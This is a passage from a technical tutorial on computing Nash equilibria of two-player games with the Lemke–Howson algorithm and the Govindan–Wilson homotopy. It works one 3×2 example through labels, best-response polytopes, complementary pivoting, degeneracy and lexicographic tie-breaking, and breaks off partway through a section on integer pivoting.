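# Path-following algorithms for computing Nash equilibria of two-player games: Lemke–Howson and the Govindan–Wilson homotopy

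## Two-player games, equilibria and the idea of following a path

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomize. His proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no procedure for finding an equilibrium. Path-following algorithms find one by starting from an artificial or easily solved problem, deforming it continuously into the game of interest, and tracing the solution until it reaches an equilibrium of the game.

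The two best-known path-following methods for two-player games are the Lemke–Howson algorithm (1964) and the Govindan–Wilson global Newton method (2003). Lemke–Howson follows the edges of two polytopes (bounded solids with flat faces) whose shape depends on the payoffs. Govindan–Wilson adds a bonus to the players' payoffs for certain strategies and follows the equilibria as the size of the bonus changes. Lemke–Howson is a special case of Govindan–Wilson, although the two look quite different.

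### Bimatrix games and best responses

A bimatrix game has a row player with m pure strategies and a column player with n. The players choose simultaneously, and two m × n matrices give their payoffs, A for the row player and B for the column player. In the following game, m is 3 and n is 2, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
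| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

A has the rows (3,3), (2,5), (0,6), and B has the rows (3,2), (2,4), (3,0). The columns are numbered 4 and 5 so that each of the five pure strategies has its own number.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. The row player's mixed strategy is x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) and the column player's is y = (y₄, y₅). The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. Against y, row i gives the row player an expected payoff of (Ay)ᵢ. Against x, column j gives the column player an expected payoff of (Bᵀx)ⱼ, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. A best response to y is a mixed strategy x that maximizes the row player's expected payoff xᵀAy, and a best response to x is a mixed strategy y that maximizes the column player's expected payoff xᵀBy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair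 (x, y) in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

Checking a pair against every possible deviation sounds like an infinite task, since there are infinitely many mixed strategies. It is not, because of a fact that von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, credits to Nash. A mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support earns the maximum:

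xᵢ > 0 implies (Ay)ᵢ = maxₖ (Ay)ₖ, and yⱼ > 0 implies (Bᵀx)ⱼ = maxₖ (Bᵀx)ₖ.

By the best-response condition, a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it plays with positive probability is also a best response. This holds because the payoff to a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs to its pure strategies, and an average reaches the maximum only if every payoff with positive weight does. Oddly, computing an equilibrium by hand therefore means choosing each player's probabilities to make the other player indifferent among the pure strategies the other player uses.

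### The three equilibria of the example

Against column 4, rows 1, 2 and 3 give the row player 3, 2 and 0, so row 1 is best. Against row 1, columns 4 and 5 give the column player 3 and 2, so column 4 is best. Hence ((1,0,0), (1,0)) is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, because the best row against column 5 is row 3, and the best column against row 3 is column 4.

Every pure strategy in this game has a single best response, so in any other equilibrium both players must mix. With y₄ = 1 − y₅, the three rows give payoffs of 3, 2 + 3y₅ and 6y₅. No value of y₅ makes all three equal, so the row player must mix exactly two rows.

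Rows 1 and 2 give the same payoff when 3 = 2 + 3y₅, so y₅ = 1/3. Both then give 3 and row 3 gives 2, as the best-response condition requires. The column player is indifferent when 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 2x₁ + 4x₂, which gives x₁ = 2x₂. The equilibrium is ((2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3)).

Rows 2 and 3 give the row player equal payoffs when 2 + 3y₅ = 6y₅, so y₅ = 2/3. Both rows then give a payoff of 4 and row 1 gives only 3, so x₁ = 0. The column player is indifferent when 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 4x₂, so x₂ = (3/2)x₃. The equilibrium is ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)).

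No equilibrium in which both players mix has the row player using only rows 1 and 3. Against any mixture of these two rows, the column player gets 3 from column 4 and at most 2 from column 5, and so has no reason to mix.

The three equilibria differ in their payoffs. The row and column players get 3 and 3 in the pure equilibrium, 3 and 8/3 in the one where the row player mixes rows 1 and 2, and 4 and 12/5 in the one where the row player mixes rows 2 and 3. An algorithm that returns only one equilibrium therefore also selects among these payoffs, even if no selection was intended.

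### Labels

The best-response condition requires each pure strategy to be either unplayed or a best response. Labels keep track of these two possibilities. The pure strategies of both players are numbered from 1 to m + n, and a mixed strategy has label k if it gives its own player's pure strategy k probability zero, or if the other player's pure strategy k is a best response to it. In the example, x has label 1, 2 or 3 when that row has probability zero, and label 4 or 5 when that column is a best response to x. Similarly, y has label 4 or 5 when that column has probability zero, and label 1, 2 or 3 when that row is a best response to y.

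A pair (x, y) is completely labeled if every number from 1 to m + n is a label of x or of y. A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when it is completely labeled, because a label k is missing exactly when a player uses strategy k although it is not a best response.

Finding the equilibria of a small game then becomes a matching exercise. Only five of the row player's mixed strategies carry three labels:

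| x | Labels of x | Labels still needed | Matching y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | (1, 0) |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | none |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | none |

The column player has one more strategy with two labels, (0, 1), whose labels are 3 and 4. It is not part of an equilibrium because no strategy of the row player has labels 1, 2 and 5.

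### Nondegenerate games

The matching works because no x in this game has more than three labels and no y has more than two. A game with this property is called nondegenerate. The usual definition is that no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than it has strategies in its support. The two definitions are equivalent. If x has s strategies in its support, it has m − s labels for unplayed rows, so it has at most m labels in total exactly when it has at most s best responses.

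Changing one payoff can make this game degenerate. If the column player received 3 instead of 0 in row 3, column 5, row 3 would have two best responses, and the point (0, 0, 1) would carry four labels. If every payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the game is nondegenerate with probability one, because a tie requires the payoffs to satisfy an equation, which happens with probability zero. But as von Stengel points out, a bimatrix game that represents a game tree is often degenerate, because the same outcome of the tree fills several cells of the matrix. For those games, pivoting algorithms need a tie-breaking rule, which in effect perturbs the payoffs by a vanishingly small amount.

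### The best-response polytopes

Labels also have a geometric form, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm works on it. Take a mixed strategy x and let v be the best payoff that the column player can get against it. Then every column satisfies (Bᵀx)ⱼ ≤ v, with equality for the best responses. Now divide x by v. The inequalities become (Bᵀx)ⱼ ≤ 1 and the unknown v drops out; the price is that the entries of x no longer sum to one. Doing the same for y yields two polytopes:

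P = {x ≥ 0 : Bᵀx ≤ 1} and Q = {y ≥ 0 : Ay ≤ 1}.

The rescaling needs positive best payoffs, but adding a constant to every entry of a matrix changes nothing strategically, so there is no loss in assuming them. For the example, P is the set of nonnegative (x₁, x₂, x₃) with

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 (label 4) and 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1 (label 5),

and Q is the set of nonnegative (y₄, y₅) with

3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1 (label 1), 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1 (label 2) and 6y₅ ≤ 1 (label 3).

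Each of the five inequalities of each polytope, including the nonnegativity constraints, has one label, and a point has that label when the inequality holds with equality. Q is a pentagon with vertices (0, 0), (1/3, 0), (2/9, 1/9), (1/12, 1/6) and (0, 1/6). P is a solid with five faces and six vertices. The equilibrium on rows 1 and 2 corresponds to the vertices (1/4, 1/8, 0) of P and (2/9, 1/9) of Q. Dividing each vertex by the sum of its entries gives that player's probabilities. For the vertex of P, the sum is 3/8 and the probabilities are (2/3, 1/3, 0). The reciprocal of that sum, 8/3, is the column player's equilibrium payoff.

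In a nondegenerate game, every equilibrium corresponds to a completely labeled pair of vertices, one from P and one from Q. The two origins also form a completely labeled pair, because the origin of P has labels 1, 2 and 3 and the origin of Q has labels 4 and 5. This pair, called the artificial equilibrium, is not a real equilibrium, since a vector of zeros cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Lemke–Howson starts there, drops one label, and moves from vertex to vertex until it picks that label up again.

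### Why not simply try everything?

The calculation that produced the three equilibria is a small case of support enumeration, which picks a support for each player, solves the linear equations that equalize payoffs, and checks that the probabilities are nonnegative and that no unplayed strategy earns more. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) classes it as brute-force search. In a nondegenerate game, the two supports of an equilibrium have equal size, because the column player uses only best responses to x, there are no more of these than rows in the support of x, and the same holds with the players exchanged. This leaves (m+n choose n) − 1 pairs to check, which is nine of the 21 pairs in the example.

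In an n × n game, the number of equal-sized support pairs still grows like 4ⁿ/√(πn). Vertex enumeration, which lists the vertices of P and Q and looks for completely labeled pairs, does better. Von Stengel traces this approach to Vorob'ev's *Equilibrium Points in Bimatrix Games* (1958) and a simplification by Harold Kuhn in 1961. McMullen's upper bound theorem of 1970 bounds the number of vertices of a polytope with a given dimension and number of faces, and for P and Q this bound grows like 2.6ⁿ/√n. With ten strategies per player, there are 184,755 equal-sized support pairs and at most 4,004 vertices in each polytope. With twenty, there are about 138 billion pairs and at most about 40 million vertices in each polytope.

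Both methods take exponential time in the worst case, because the list of equilibria can be exponentially long. If both payoff matrices are the n × n identity matrix, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. Quint and Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate n × n game has more, but von Stengel constructed counterexamples for n ≥ 6, whose number of equilibria grows like 2.414ⁿ/√n.

In a zero-sum game, where B = −A, one equilibrium can be found by solving a single linear program and its dual, without searching over supports. General bimatrix games also have linear constraints, but each label adds the condition that either the probability of a strategy or its shortfall from the best payoff must be zero. Von Stengel writes the constraints and these conditions together as a linear complementarity problem. Linear programming does not handle such either/or conditions. A path-following algorithm handles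 them by allowing at most a controlled part of them to be violated along the path.

### Following a path

A homotopy is a continuous deformation of an easily solved problem into the problem to be solved. The NEOS Guide's *Homotopy Methods* has a simple recipe for an equation f(x) = 0. Pick any point x₀ and consider

λf(x) + (1 − λ)(x − x₀) = 0

for λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the only solution is x₀, and at λ = 1 the solutions are those of the original equation. The hope is that a curve of solutions joins the two.

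The obvious way to trace the curve is to raise λ in small steps and correct x after each one. This can fail even with a single unknown. Borkovsky, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2010), in *A User's Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method*, use an equation that one can rearrange as

67.5x − 96.923x² + 46.154x³ − 15.289 = λ/(1 + λ⁴).

At λ = 0 the equation has the solution x = 0.5. As x increases from there, the left side rises until x is about 0.65, falls until x is about 0.75, and then rises again. The right side increases with λ over the relevant range. So x increases with λ until λ is about 0.314. For slightly larger λ there is no solution nearby, but the curve of solutions bends back, with x still increasing while λ drops to about 0.290. It then turns forward again and continues to λ = 1, where x is about 0.88. At λ = 0.3 the equation has three solutions, 0.610, 0.707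 and 0.783, all on this curve.

The remedy is to stop treating λ as the clock. Let a third variable s measure progress along the curve and let both x and λ depend on it. If H(x, λ) = 0 is the equation, differentiating with respect to s gives a direction of travel,

x′(s) = ∂H/∂λ and λ′(s) = −∂H/∂x,

up to the choice of which way to go. Where ∂H/∂x changes sign, λ reverses, and the method carries on.

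The curve that leaves the starting point must reach λ = 1 if the starting problem has exactly one solution and the curves of solutions have no branches or dead ends and stay in a bounded region. It cannot return to λ = 0, because there is no second solution there, and it cannot stop or run off to infinity. Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, base the general case on a 1960 theorem of Felix Browder, by which a continuous family of maps from a compact convex set to itself has a connected set of fixed points that stretches from λ = 0 to λ = 1. Mixed strategies form a compact convex set, so the theorem applies to games. There can also be other curves, including closed loops and curves that begin and end at λ = 1. A method that follows only the curve from the starting point misses the solutions on those other curves.

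One can deform one game into another by interpolating their payoffs. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, take (1 − t) times the payoffs of an easy game plus t times those of the target game, and they too warn that the path need not be monotonic in t. With two players, the path consists of straight pieces, and an algorithm can follow it exactly in a finite number of linear steps. With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions are nonlinear, and an algorithm can follow the path only approximately.

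### From Nash to Govindan and Wilson

Nash's 1950 note defines an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and proves that one exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. His second proof, in 1951, used Brouwer's. In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published the first path-following algorithm for bimatrix games, which also gives an elementary proof, independent of Nash's, that nondegenerate bimatrix games have an equilibrium. In 1974 Lloyd Shapley restated the algorithm in terms of labels on the players' strategy sets, which is how most textbooks now teach it. RAND's summary of Shapley's paper, *A Note on the Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, calls the algorithm an "efficient computational method", but later work showed that it is inefficient in the worst case.

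The Govindan–Wilson method is based on the structure theorem, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proved in 1986. They showed that the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria is, up to continuous deformation, a copy of the space of games. In *A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria*, Govindan and Wilson (2003) used this theorem to express a homotopy between games as a dynamical system, which they traced with a technique that Stephen Smale devised for solving equations.

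## The Lemke–Howson algorithm

The algorithm keeps one vertex x of P and one vertex y of Q, and changes one of them at a time. It starts at the artificial equilibrium (0, 0), where the two vertices together have all m + n labels. The user chooses one label to give up, the missing label k. After that there is nothing left to choose:

1. One of the two vertices has label k. Move it along the edge that leaves the face with label k and stays on all the vertex's other faces.
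2. The edge ends at a vertex with one new label. If the new label is k, stop. The pair is completely labeled again, and rescaling x and y to probabilities gives an equilibrium.
3. If the new label is not k, the vertex in the other polytope already has it. Move that other vertex along the edge that leaves the face with the duplicate label, and go back to step 2.

In a nondegenerate game, each of these moves is uniquely determined. A vertex of P lies on exactly m faces, and any m − 1 of them meet in a line, so exactly one edge leaves a given face and stays on the others. Because P and Q are bounded, the edge ends at another vertex, which lies on exactly one face that the old vertex does not. Neither polytope has two faces with the same label, so a duplicate label always has one copy in P and one in Q. Dropping the newer copy would undo the last move, so the algorithm drops the older one, which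 is in the other polytope. The moves therefore alternate between P and Q.

### Two paths in the example

The table shows the path in the 3 × 2 game when the missing label is 2. It gives x and y as probabilities, except at the origin, which has none.

| Step | Move | x | Labels of x | y | Labels of y | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | origin | 1, 2, 3 | origin | 4, 5 | none |
| 1 | x drops 2, picks up 5 | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | origin | 4, 5 | 5 |
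| 2 | y drops 5, picks up 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 3 |
| 3 | x drops 3, picks up 4 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | y drops 4, picks up 2 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 | (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 | none |

In terms of strategies, the row player plays row 2 after step 1, and column 5 is the best response to it. After step 2 the column player plays column 5, to which row 3 is the best response. Step 3 shifts probability from row 2 to row 3 until column 4 does as well as column 5 against the mixture. Step 4 shifts probability from column 5 to column 4 until row 2 does as well as row 3 and is therefore a best response. Label 2 is then present again, so the algorithm stops at the equilibrium with payoffs 4 and 12/5.

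Lemke–Howson differs from play in which the players take turns improving their payoffs. Such players would also go from row 2 to column 5 and then to row 3, but the row player would move to row 3 entirely, since it gives a payoff of 6 against column 5 and row 2 gives only 5. The column player would then switch to column 4 and the row player to row 1, and they would settle at the pure equilibrium. Lemke–Howson instead stops the shift toward row 3 at the mixture where a new best response appears.

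Between steps 2 and 4, only row 2 violates the equilibrium conditions, because the row player uses it although its payoff is lower than row 3's. The shortfall is 1 after steps 2 and 3. In step 4 it equals 3y₅ − 2, which falls to 0 as y₅ falls from 1 to 2/3. Giving row 2 a bonus equal to the shortfall would make each of these strategy pairs an equilibrium. In this sense, Lemke–Howson is a special case of the Govindan–Wilson homotopy. Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths*, state this equivalence for any missing label.

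The path for missing label 1 is shorter. Dropping label 1 moves x from the origin to row 1, where column 4 is the best response, so x picks up label 4. Label 4 is now a duplicate, and dropping it moves y from the origin to column 4. Row 1 is the best response to column 4, so y picks up label 1 and the algorithm stops after two steps at the pure equilibrium ((1, 0, 0), (1, 0)). The missing label therefore affects which equilibrium the algorithm finds. It can be any of the m + n labels, five in this game, and is the only choice in the algorithm.

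### Why the path must end

Nothing measurable improves from step to step, so the proof that the algorithm ends cannot rest on steady progress. It rests on counting edges.

Fix the missing label k and consider all pairs of vertices, one from P and one from Q, that have every label except possibly k. Each vertex of P has exactly m labels and each vertex of Q exactly n, so every pair has m + n labels, counting duplicates twice. There are two cases.

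- The pair has all m + n labels. Each label then occurs once, and the only label that the pair can afford to drop is k. Exactly one edge leads away.
- The pair lacks k. Its m + n labels then come from only m + n − 1 different numbers, so exactly one label occurs twice. The pair can drop either copy, one in P and one in Q, and nothing else. Exactly two edges lead away.

Suppose that the path came back to a pair it had already visited, and consider the first pair it revisits. This cannot be the starting pair, because the path has already used that pair's only edge. It cannot be a later pair, because the path has already used both of that pair's edges, one to arrive and one to leave. Coming back along either edge would mean that the pair just before was also a repeat, and there is no third edge. So the path never repeats a pair. Since P and Q have finitely many vertices, the path must stop,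 and it can stop only at a completely labeled pair other than the one it started from.

That pair is a Nash equilibrium because the path cannot return to (0, 0), and x and y are both nonzero in every other completely labeled pair. If x is 0, it has only the labels 1 to m, so y must have the labels m + 1 to m + n, which only the origin of Q has. By the same argument, x must be 0 if y is 0.

Herings and Peeters illustrate the argument with a haunted house. Every room has at most two doors, the house has one entrance, and a visitor followed in by a ghost cannot turn back. Whenever a room has a second door, the visitor goes through it. Returning to an earlier room would require that room to have a third door, and the house has finitely many rooms, so the visitor eventually reaches a room with only one door, which is safe.

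Savani's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games*, gives the slightly stronger result that the path never returns to a vertex of P after leaving it, even in combination with a different vertex of Q. The same holds with P and Q exchanged. If the path left a vertex x and came back to it, x would occur in three different pairs on the path. The three vertices of Q in these pairs would all need the same n − 1 labels to supplement those of x, so they would all lie on one line. This is impossible because an edge of a polytope has only two end points.

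The number of steps in the path is therefore at most the total number of vertices of P and Q, minus two. In the example this bound is 9, and the paths for labels 2 and 1 have four steps and two steps. For a 10 × 10 game the bound is at most 8,006, because each polytope has at most 4,004 vertices. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the game, and for some families of games the path lengths do too.

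Savani also shows that if the path arrives at a vertex x that belongs to some equilibrium (x, y), it has either reached that equilibrium or will reach it in the next step. If it has not yet reached it, the current vertex of Q differs from y in a single label, with a duplicate label where y has the missing one. Dropping the duplicate leads to y. In the example, x arrives at (0, 3/5, 2/5) in step 3, and step 4 completes the equilibrium.

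### The number of equilibria is odd

The same count of edges shows that the number of equilibria of a game, including those that the algorithm does not find, is odd. The pairs of vertices that have all labels except possibly k form a graph, in which two pairs are connected if a single step leads from one to the other. Each pair has one or two connections, so the graph consists of separate paths and closed loops. The completely labeled pairs are exactly those with one connection, so they are the ends of the paths. Every path has two ends, so the number of completely labeled pairs is even. One of them is the artificial equilibrium, and the others are the equilibria of the game, so their number is odd.

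In the example, P has six vertices and Q has five, which makes 30 pairs. Eight of these have the labels 1, 3, 4 and 5. Five of the eight lie on the path in the table, from the origin to the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3. The other three form a second path, which starts at the pure equilibrium, where x has the labels 2, 3 and 4 and y has 1 and 5. First x drops label 2, moves to (2/3, 1/3, 0) and picks up label 5. Then y drops label 5, moves to (2/3, 1/3) and picks up label 2. The second path ends there, at the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2. The four ends of the two paths are the artificial equilibrium and three real ones.

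Closed loops can occur in larger games, though not in this example. Savani gives one in a game built from six-dimensional polytopes. Loops do not affect the theorem, since they have no ends. They also do not affect the algorithm, because both connections of every pair on a loop are part of the loop, so no path from outside can enter.

Lemke and Howson (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games*, gave the proof in algebraic form and showed that a nondegenerate game has a finite, odd number of equilibria. An odd number cannot be zero, so every such game has an equilibrium. Anyone who has found two equilibria of such a game also knows that there is at least one more. Shapley later showed that the two ends of each path have opposite signs, called indices.

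Lemke and Howson noted that their proof is valid over any ordered field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison, such as the rational numbers. A two-player game with rational payoffs therefore has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. The fixed-point theorems that Nash used do not show this, because they depend on limits, and a sequence of rational numbers can have an irrational limit.

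### The linear complementarity problem

A computer does not need the geometry. It works with linear equations, and these come from giving each inequality of P and Q a slack variable, the amount by which the left side falls short of 1. The row player's slack variables are r = 1 − Ay and the column player's are s = 1 − Bᵀx. Put the two players' variables together as z = (x, y) and w = (r, s), let q be a column of ones, and define the square matrix C with m + n rows by

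C = ( 0  A ; Bᵀ  0 ),

where the semicolon separates the upper blocks from the lower ones. The equilibrium problem becomes

z ≥ 0, w = q − Cz ≥ 0, zᵀw = 0.

This is a linear complementarity problem. The first two conditions are linear and describe the points of P and Q. The last requires the sum z₁w₁ + … + zₘ₊ₙwₘ₊ₙ to be zero, and since no entry of z or w is negative, every product must be zero. The equation zₖwₖ = 0 means that strategy k is unplayed (zₖ = 0) or a best response (wₖ = 0), which is the condition for having label k.

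In the example, with z = (x₁, x₂, x₃, y₄, y₅) and w = (r₁, r₂, r₃, s₄, s₅), the matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y₄ | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| r₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| r₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| s₄ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| s₅ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blocks of zeros are there because a player's payoffs from the pure strategies depend only on the other player's mixture. They split the system into two halves that share no variables, one for P and one for Q.

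The problem always has the solution z = 0, w = q, which is the artificial equilibrium. To find another solution, Lemke–Howson keeps zₖwₖ = 0 for every k except the missing label, for which the product may be positive along the way.

The same formulation can be used to look for symmetric equilibria. A game is symmetric if it stays the same when the players change roles, so that the column player's matrix is the transpose of the row player's. If the row player's matrix is C, a nonzero solution z can be rescaled to give a mixed strategy that is a best response to itself. Savani describes a version of Lemke–Howson for this case that moves through a single polytope, {z ≥ 0 : Cz ≤ 1}, which contains both copies of a duplicate label. For example, in the 2 × 2 game of chicken where the row player's matrix has rows (2, 2) and (4, 1), the symmetric version starts from z = 0 with label 1 missing, then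 goes to (1/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/3). Rescaling gives the mixed strategy (1/3, 2/3) for both players. With row 1 as the missing label, the ordinary algorithm instead reaches the pure equilibrium in which the row player chooses row 1 and the column player chooses column 2.

### A pivot in numbers

At a vertex of P and a vertex of Q, m + n of the variables are zero, and the labels of the pair are the indices of these variables. The equations express the remaining variables, called basic, in terms of the zero ones. A pivot lets one of the zero variables become positive and makes one of the basic variables zero in exchange. At the start all of x and y are zero, and the equations of the example read

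r₁ = 1 − 3y₄ − 3y₅
r₂ = 1 − 2y₄ − 5y₅
r₃ = 1 − 6y₅

s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃
s₅ = 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂

With label 2 missing, the first variable to enter is x₂. As x₂ grows and x₁ and x₃ stay at zero, s₄ reaches zero at x₂ = 1/2 and s₅ reaches zero at x₂ = 1/4. The minimum ratio test chooses the smaller of these ratios, 1/4, because at x₂ = 1/2 the slack s₅ would be −1 and the point would lie outside P. So s₅ leaves. Solving its equation for x₂ and putting the result into the equation for s₄ gives

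x₂ = 1/4 − (1/2)x₁ − (1/4)s₅
s₄ = 1/2 − 2x₁ − 3x₃ + (1/2)s₅

This is the vertex (0, 1/4, 0) of P, where x₁, x₃ and s₅ are zero and the labels are 1, 3 and 5. The next variable to enter is the partner of the one that has just left. The partner of s₅ is y₅, since both have the index 5. This rule, complementary pivoting, is the algebraic form of dropping the duplicate label. The whole computation takes four pivots:

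| Entering variable | Ratios | Leaving variable |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | s₄: 1/2, s₅: 1/4 | s₅ |
| y₅ | r₁: 1/3, r₂: 1/5, r₃: 1/6 | r₃ |
| x₃ | s₄: 1/6 | s₄ |
| y₄ | r₁: 1/6, r₂: 1/12 | r₂ |

The third pivot has only one ratio because x₃ does not appear in the equation for x₂, so increasing x₃ cannot make x₂ negative. The computation stops when a variable with index 2 leaves the basis, which happens in the fourth pivot, when r₂ leaves. The basic variables are then x₂ = 1/4, x₃ = 1/6, y₄ = 1/12, y₅ = 1/6 and r₁ = 1/4. The entries of x sum to 5/12 and those of y to 1/4. Dividing by these sums gives the equilibrium ((0, 3/5, 2/5), (1/3, 2/3)). The reciprocals of the sums, 12/5 and 4, are the payoffs of the column player and the row player, respectively.

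The Lemke–Howson algorithm uses the same pivots as George Dantzig's simplex algorithm for linear programming. As Savani points out, the two methods differ only in how they choose the entering variable. The simplex algorithm chooses one that improves the objective function, often from several candidates. Lemke–Howson has no objective function, and the variable that has just left determines the one that enters.

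Von Stengel notes that Lemke and Howson originally assumed negative entries in A and B. P and Q are then unbounded, and the path begins at the end of an infinitely long edge instead of at the origin. One can also pivot directly on the probabilities and the two best payoffs, without dividing by the payoffs first. This avoids the rescaling at the end but makes the starting point less simple. In this version, the slack variable of the missing label equals the bonus that would make the current pair an equilibrium.

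Each pivot takes polynomial time in exact rational arithmetic. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to compute the neighboring vertex. If the algorithm is slow on a game, it is because it makes many pivots.

### Ties in degenerate games

The algorithm requires each edge to end at a vertex with exactly one new label. In a degenerate game, an edge can end at a vertex with two new labels. Two slack variables then reach zero simultaneously, so the minimum ratio test does not determine a unique next step.

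Take the degenerate version of the example, with 3 instead of 0 for the column player in row 3, column 5. The column player's slack variables are then

s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃
s₅ = 1 − 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 3x₃

If label 3 is missing, x₃ enters the basis, and both slack variables reach zero at x₃ = 1/3. The two ways of breaking the tie lead to different equilibria.

- If s₅ leaves, y₅ enters. The ratios are again 1/3, 1/5 and 1/6, so r₃ leaves and the algorithm stops. The equilibrium is row 3 and column 5, with payoffs 6 and 3.
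- If s₄ leaves, y₄ enters and r₁ leaves. Then x₁ enters and x₃ leaves, and the algorithm stops. The equilibrium is row 1 and column 4, with payoffs 3 and 3.

Both results are correct, but an arbitrary tie-break changes the row player's payoff by a factor of two. Careless tie-breaking can also keep the algorithm from terminating. After a tie, a basic variable has the value zero, and the next pivot may exchange variables without moving to a new point. A series of such pivots can return to an earlier set of basic variables and then repeat forever. The proof of termination does not rule this out, because it assumes that every vertex of P has exactly m labels and every vertex of Q exactly n.

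Lemke and Howson already suggested the remedy, lexicographic perturbation. It changes the right-hand sides of the equations by different tiny amounts, so that no two slack variables can reach zero together. In the example, the 1 in the equation for s₄ becomes 1 + ε and the 1 in the equation for s₅ becomes 1 + ε², where ε is a small positive number. The ratios become (1 + ε)/3 and (1 + ε²)/3. For any ε between 0 and 1 the second ratio is smaller, so s₅ leaves.

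The computation doesn't need a specific value of ε. Every ratio in the perturbed problem is a polynomial in ε, and for sufficiently small ε the comparison of two polynomials depends on the first coefficient in which they differ, starting with the constant term. The test is called lexicographic because it compares rows of coefficients the way a dictionary orders words. In the example the rows are (1/3, 1/3, 0) for s₄ and (1/3, 0, 1/3) for s₅. They agree in the first position, and s₅ has the smaller entry in the second. Von Stengel shows that no two rows can agree in every position, so the leaving variable is always unique. The algorithm already stores these coefficients for its pivots, so the rule adds almost no work, and none when there are no ties.

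The perturbed problem is nondegenerate, so the argument about edges applies to it. The path ends at a set of basic variables that solves the perturbed problem for all small ε. Setting ε to zero leaves every variable nonnegative and every product zₖwₖ equal to zero, so the result is an exact equilibrium of the original game. With the perturbation, the Lemke–Howson algorithm gives a proof that every bimatrix game, degenerate or not, has an equilibrium.

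The rule determines which variable leaves, but the choice is still arbitrary. If the example assigned ε to column 5 and ε² to column 4, s₄ would leave and the algorithm would find the equilibrium with payoffs 3 and 3. The order of the strategies can thus determine which equilibrium of a degenerate game the algorithm returns. In a nondegenerate game the order has no effect, provided that the missing label refers to the same strategy.

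The theorem that the number of equilibria is odd does not hold for degenerate games. The modified example has infinitely many equilibria, because row 3 forms an equilibrium with every mixture that gives column 5 a probability of at least 2/3. A degenerate game can also have a finite, even number of equilibria. For example, the 2 × 2 game in which both players receive 1 in the top left cell and 0 everywhere else has exactly two equilibria, the top left cell and the bottom right cell. The bottom right cell is an equilibrium only because each player is indifferent between the two strategies when the other plays the second.

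No polynomial-time algorithm is known for testing whether a bimatrix game is degenerate. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Du that the problem is NP-complete, even if most payoffs are zero. A program that includes the lexicographic rule does not need to test for degeneracy before it runs, because the rule handles any ties on the path and ties off the path do not affect the run.

### Exact arithmetic

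Floating-point arithmetic is risky here because the minimum ratio test compares ratios that may be nearly equal. If rounding reverses the order of two such ratios, the wrong variable leaves the basis, another variable becomes slightly negative, and the path leaves the polytope. Rounding can also create a false tie or hide a real one. If the payoffs are rational, exact arithmetic avoids these problems. We can then assume the payoffs are integers, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change the equilibria.

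Working with fractions is possible but slow, since each operation requires reducing fractions to lowest terms. Integer pivoting keeps a whole table of equations over one common denominator. In the example, the equations for P are

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + s₄ = 1
2x₁ + 4x₂ + s₅ = 1

When x₂ enters and s₅ leaves, the pivot element is the coefficient 4 of x₂ in the second equation. Instead of dividing by 4, multiply the first equation by 4 and subtract twice the second:

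8x₁ + 12x₃ + 4s₄ − 2s₅ = 2

When x₃ enters and s₄ leaves, the pivot element is the coefficient 12 in this new equation. Multiply the other equation by 12, which gives 24x₁ + 48x₂ + 12s₅ = 12. Now every coefficient is divisible by the previous pivot element, 4, and dividing by it leaves

6x₁ + 12x₂ + 3s₅ = 3

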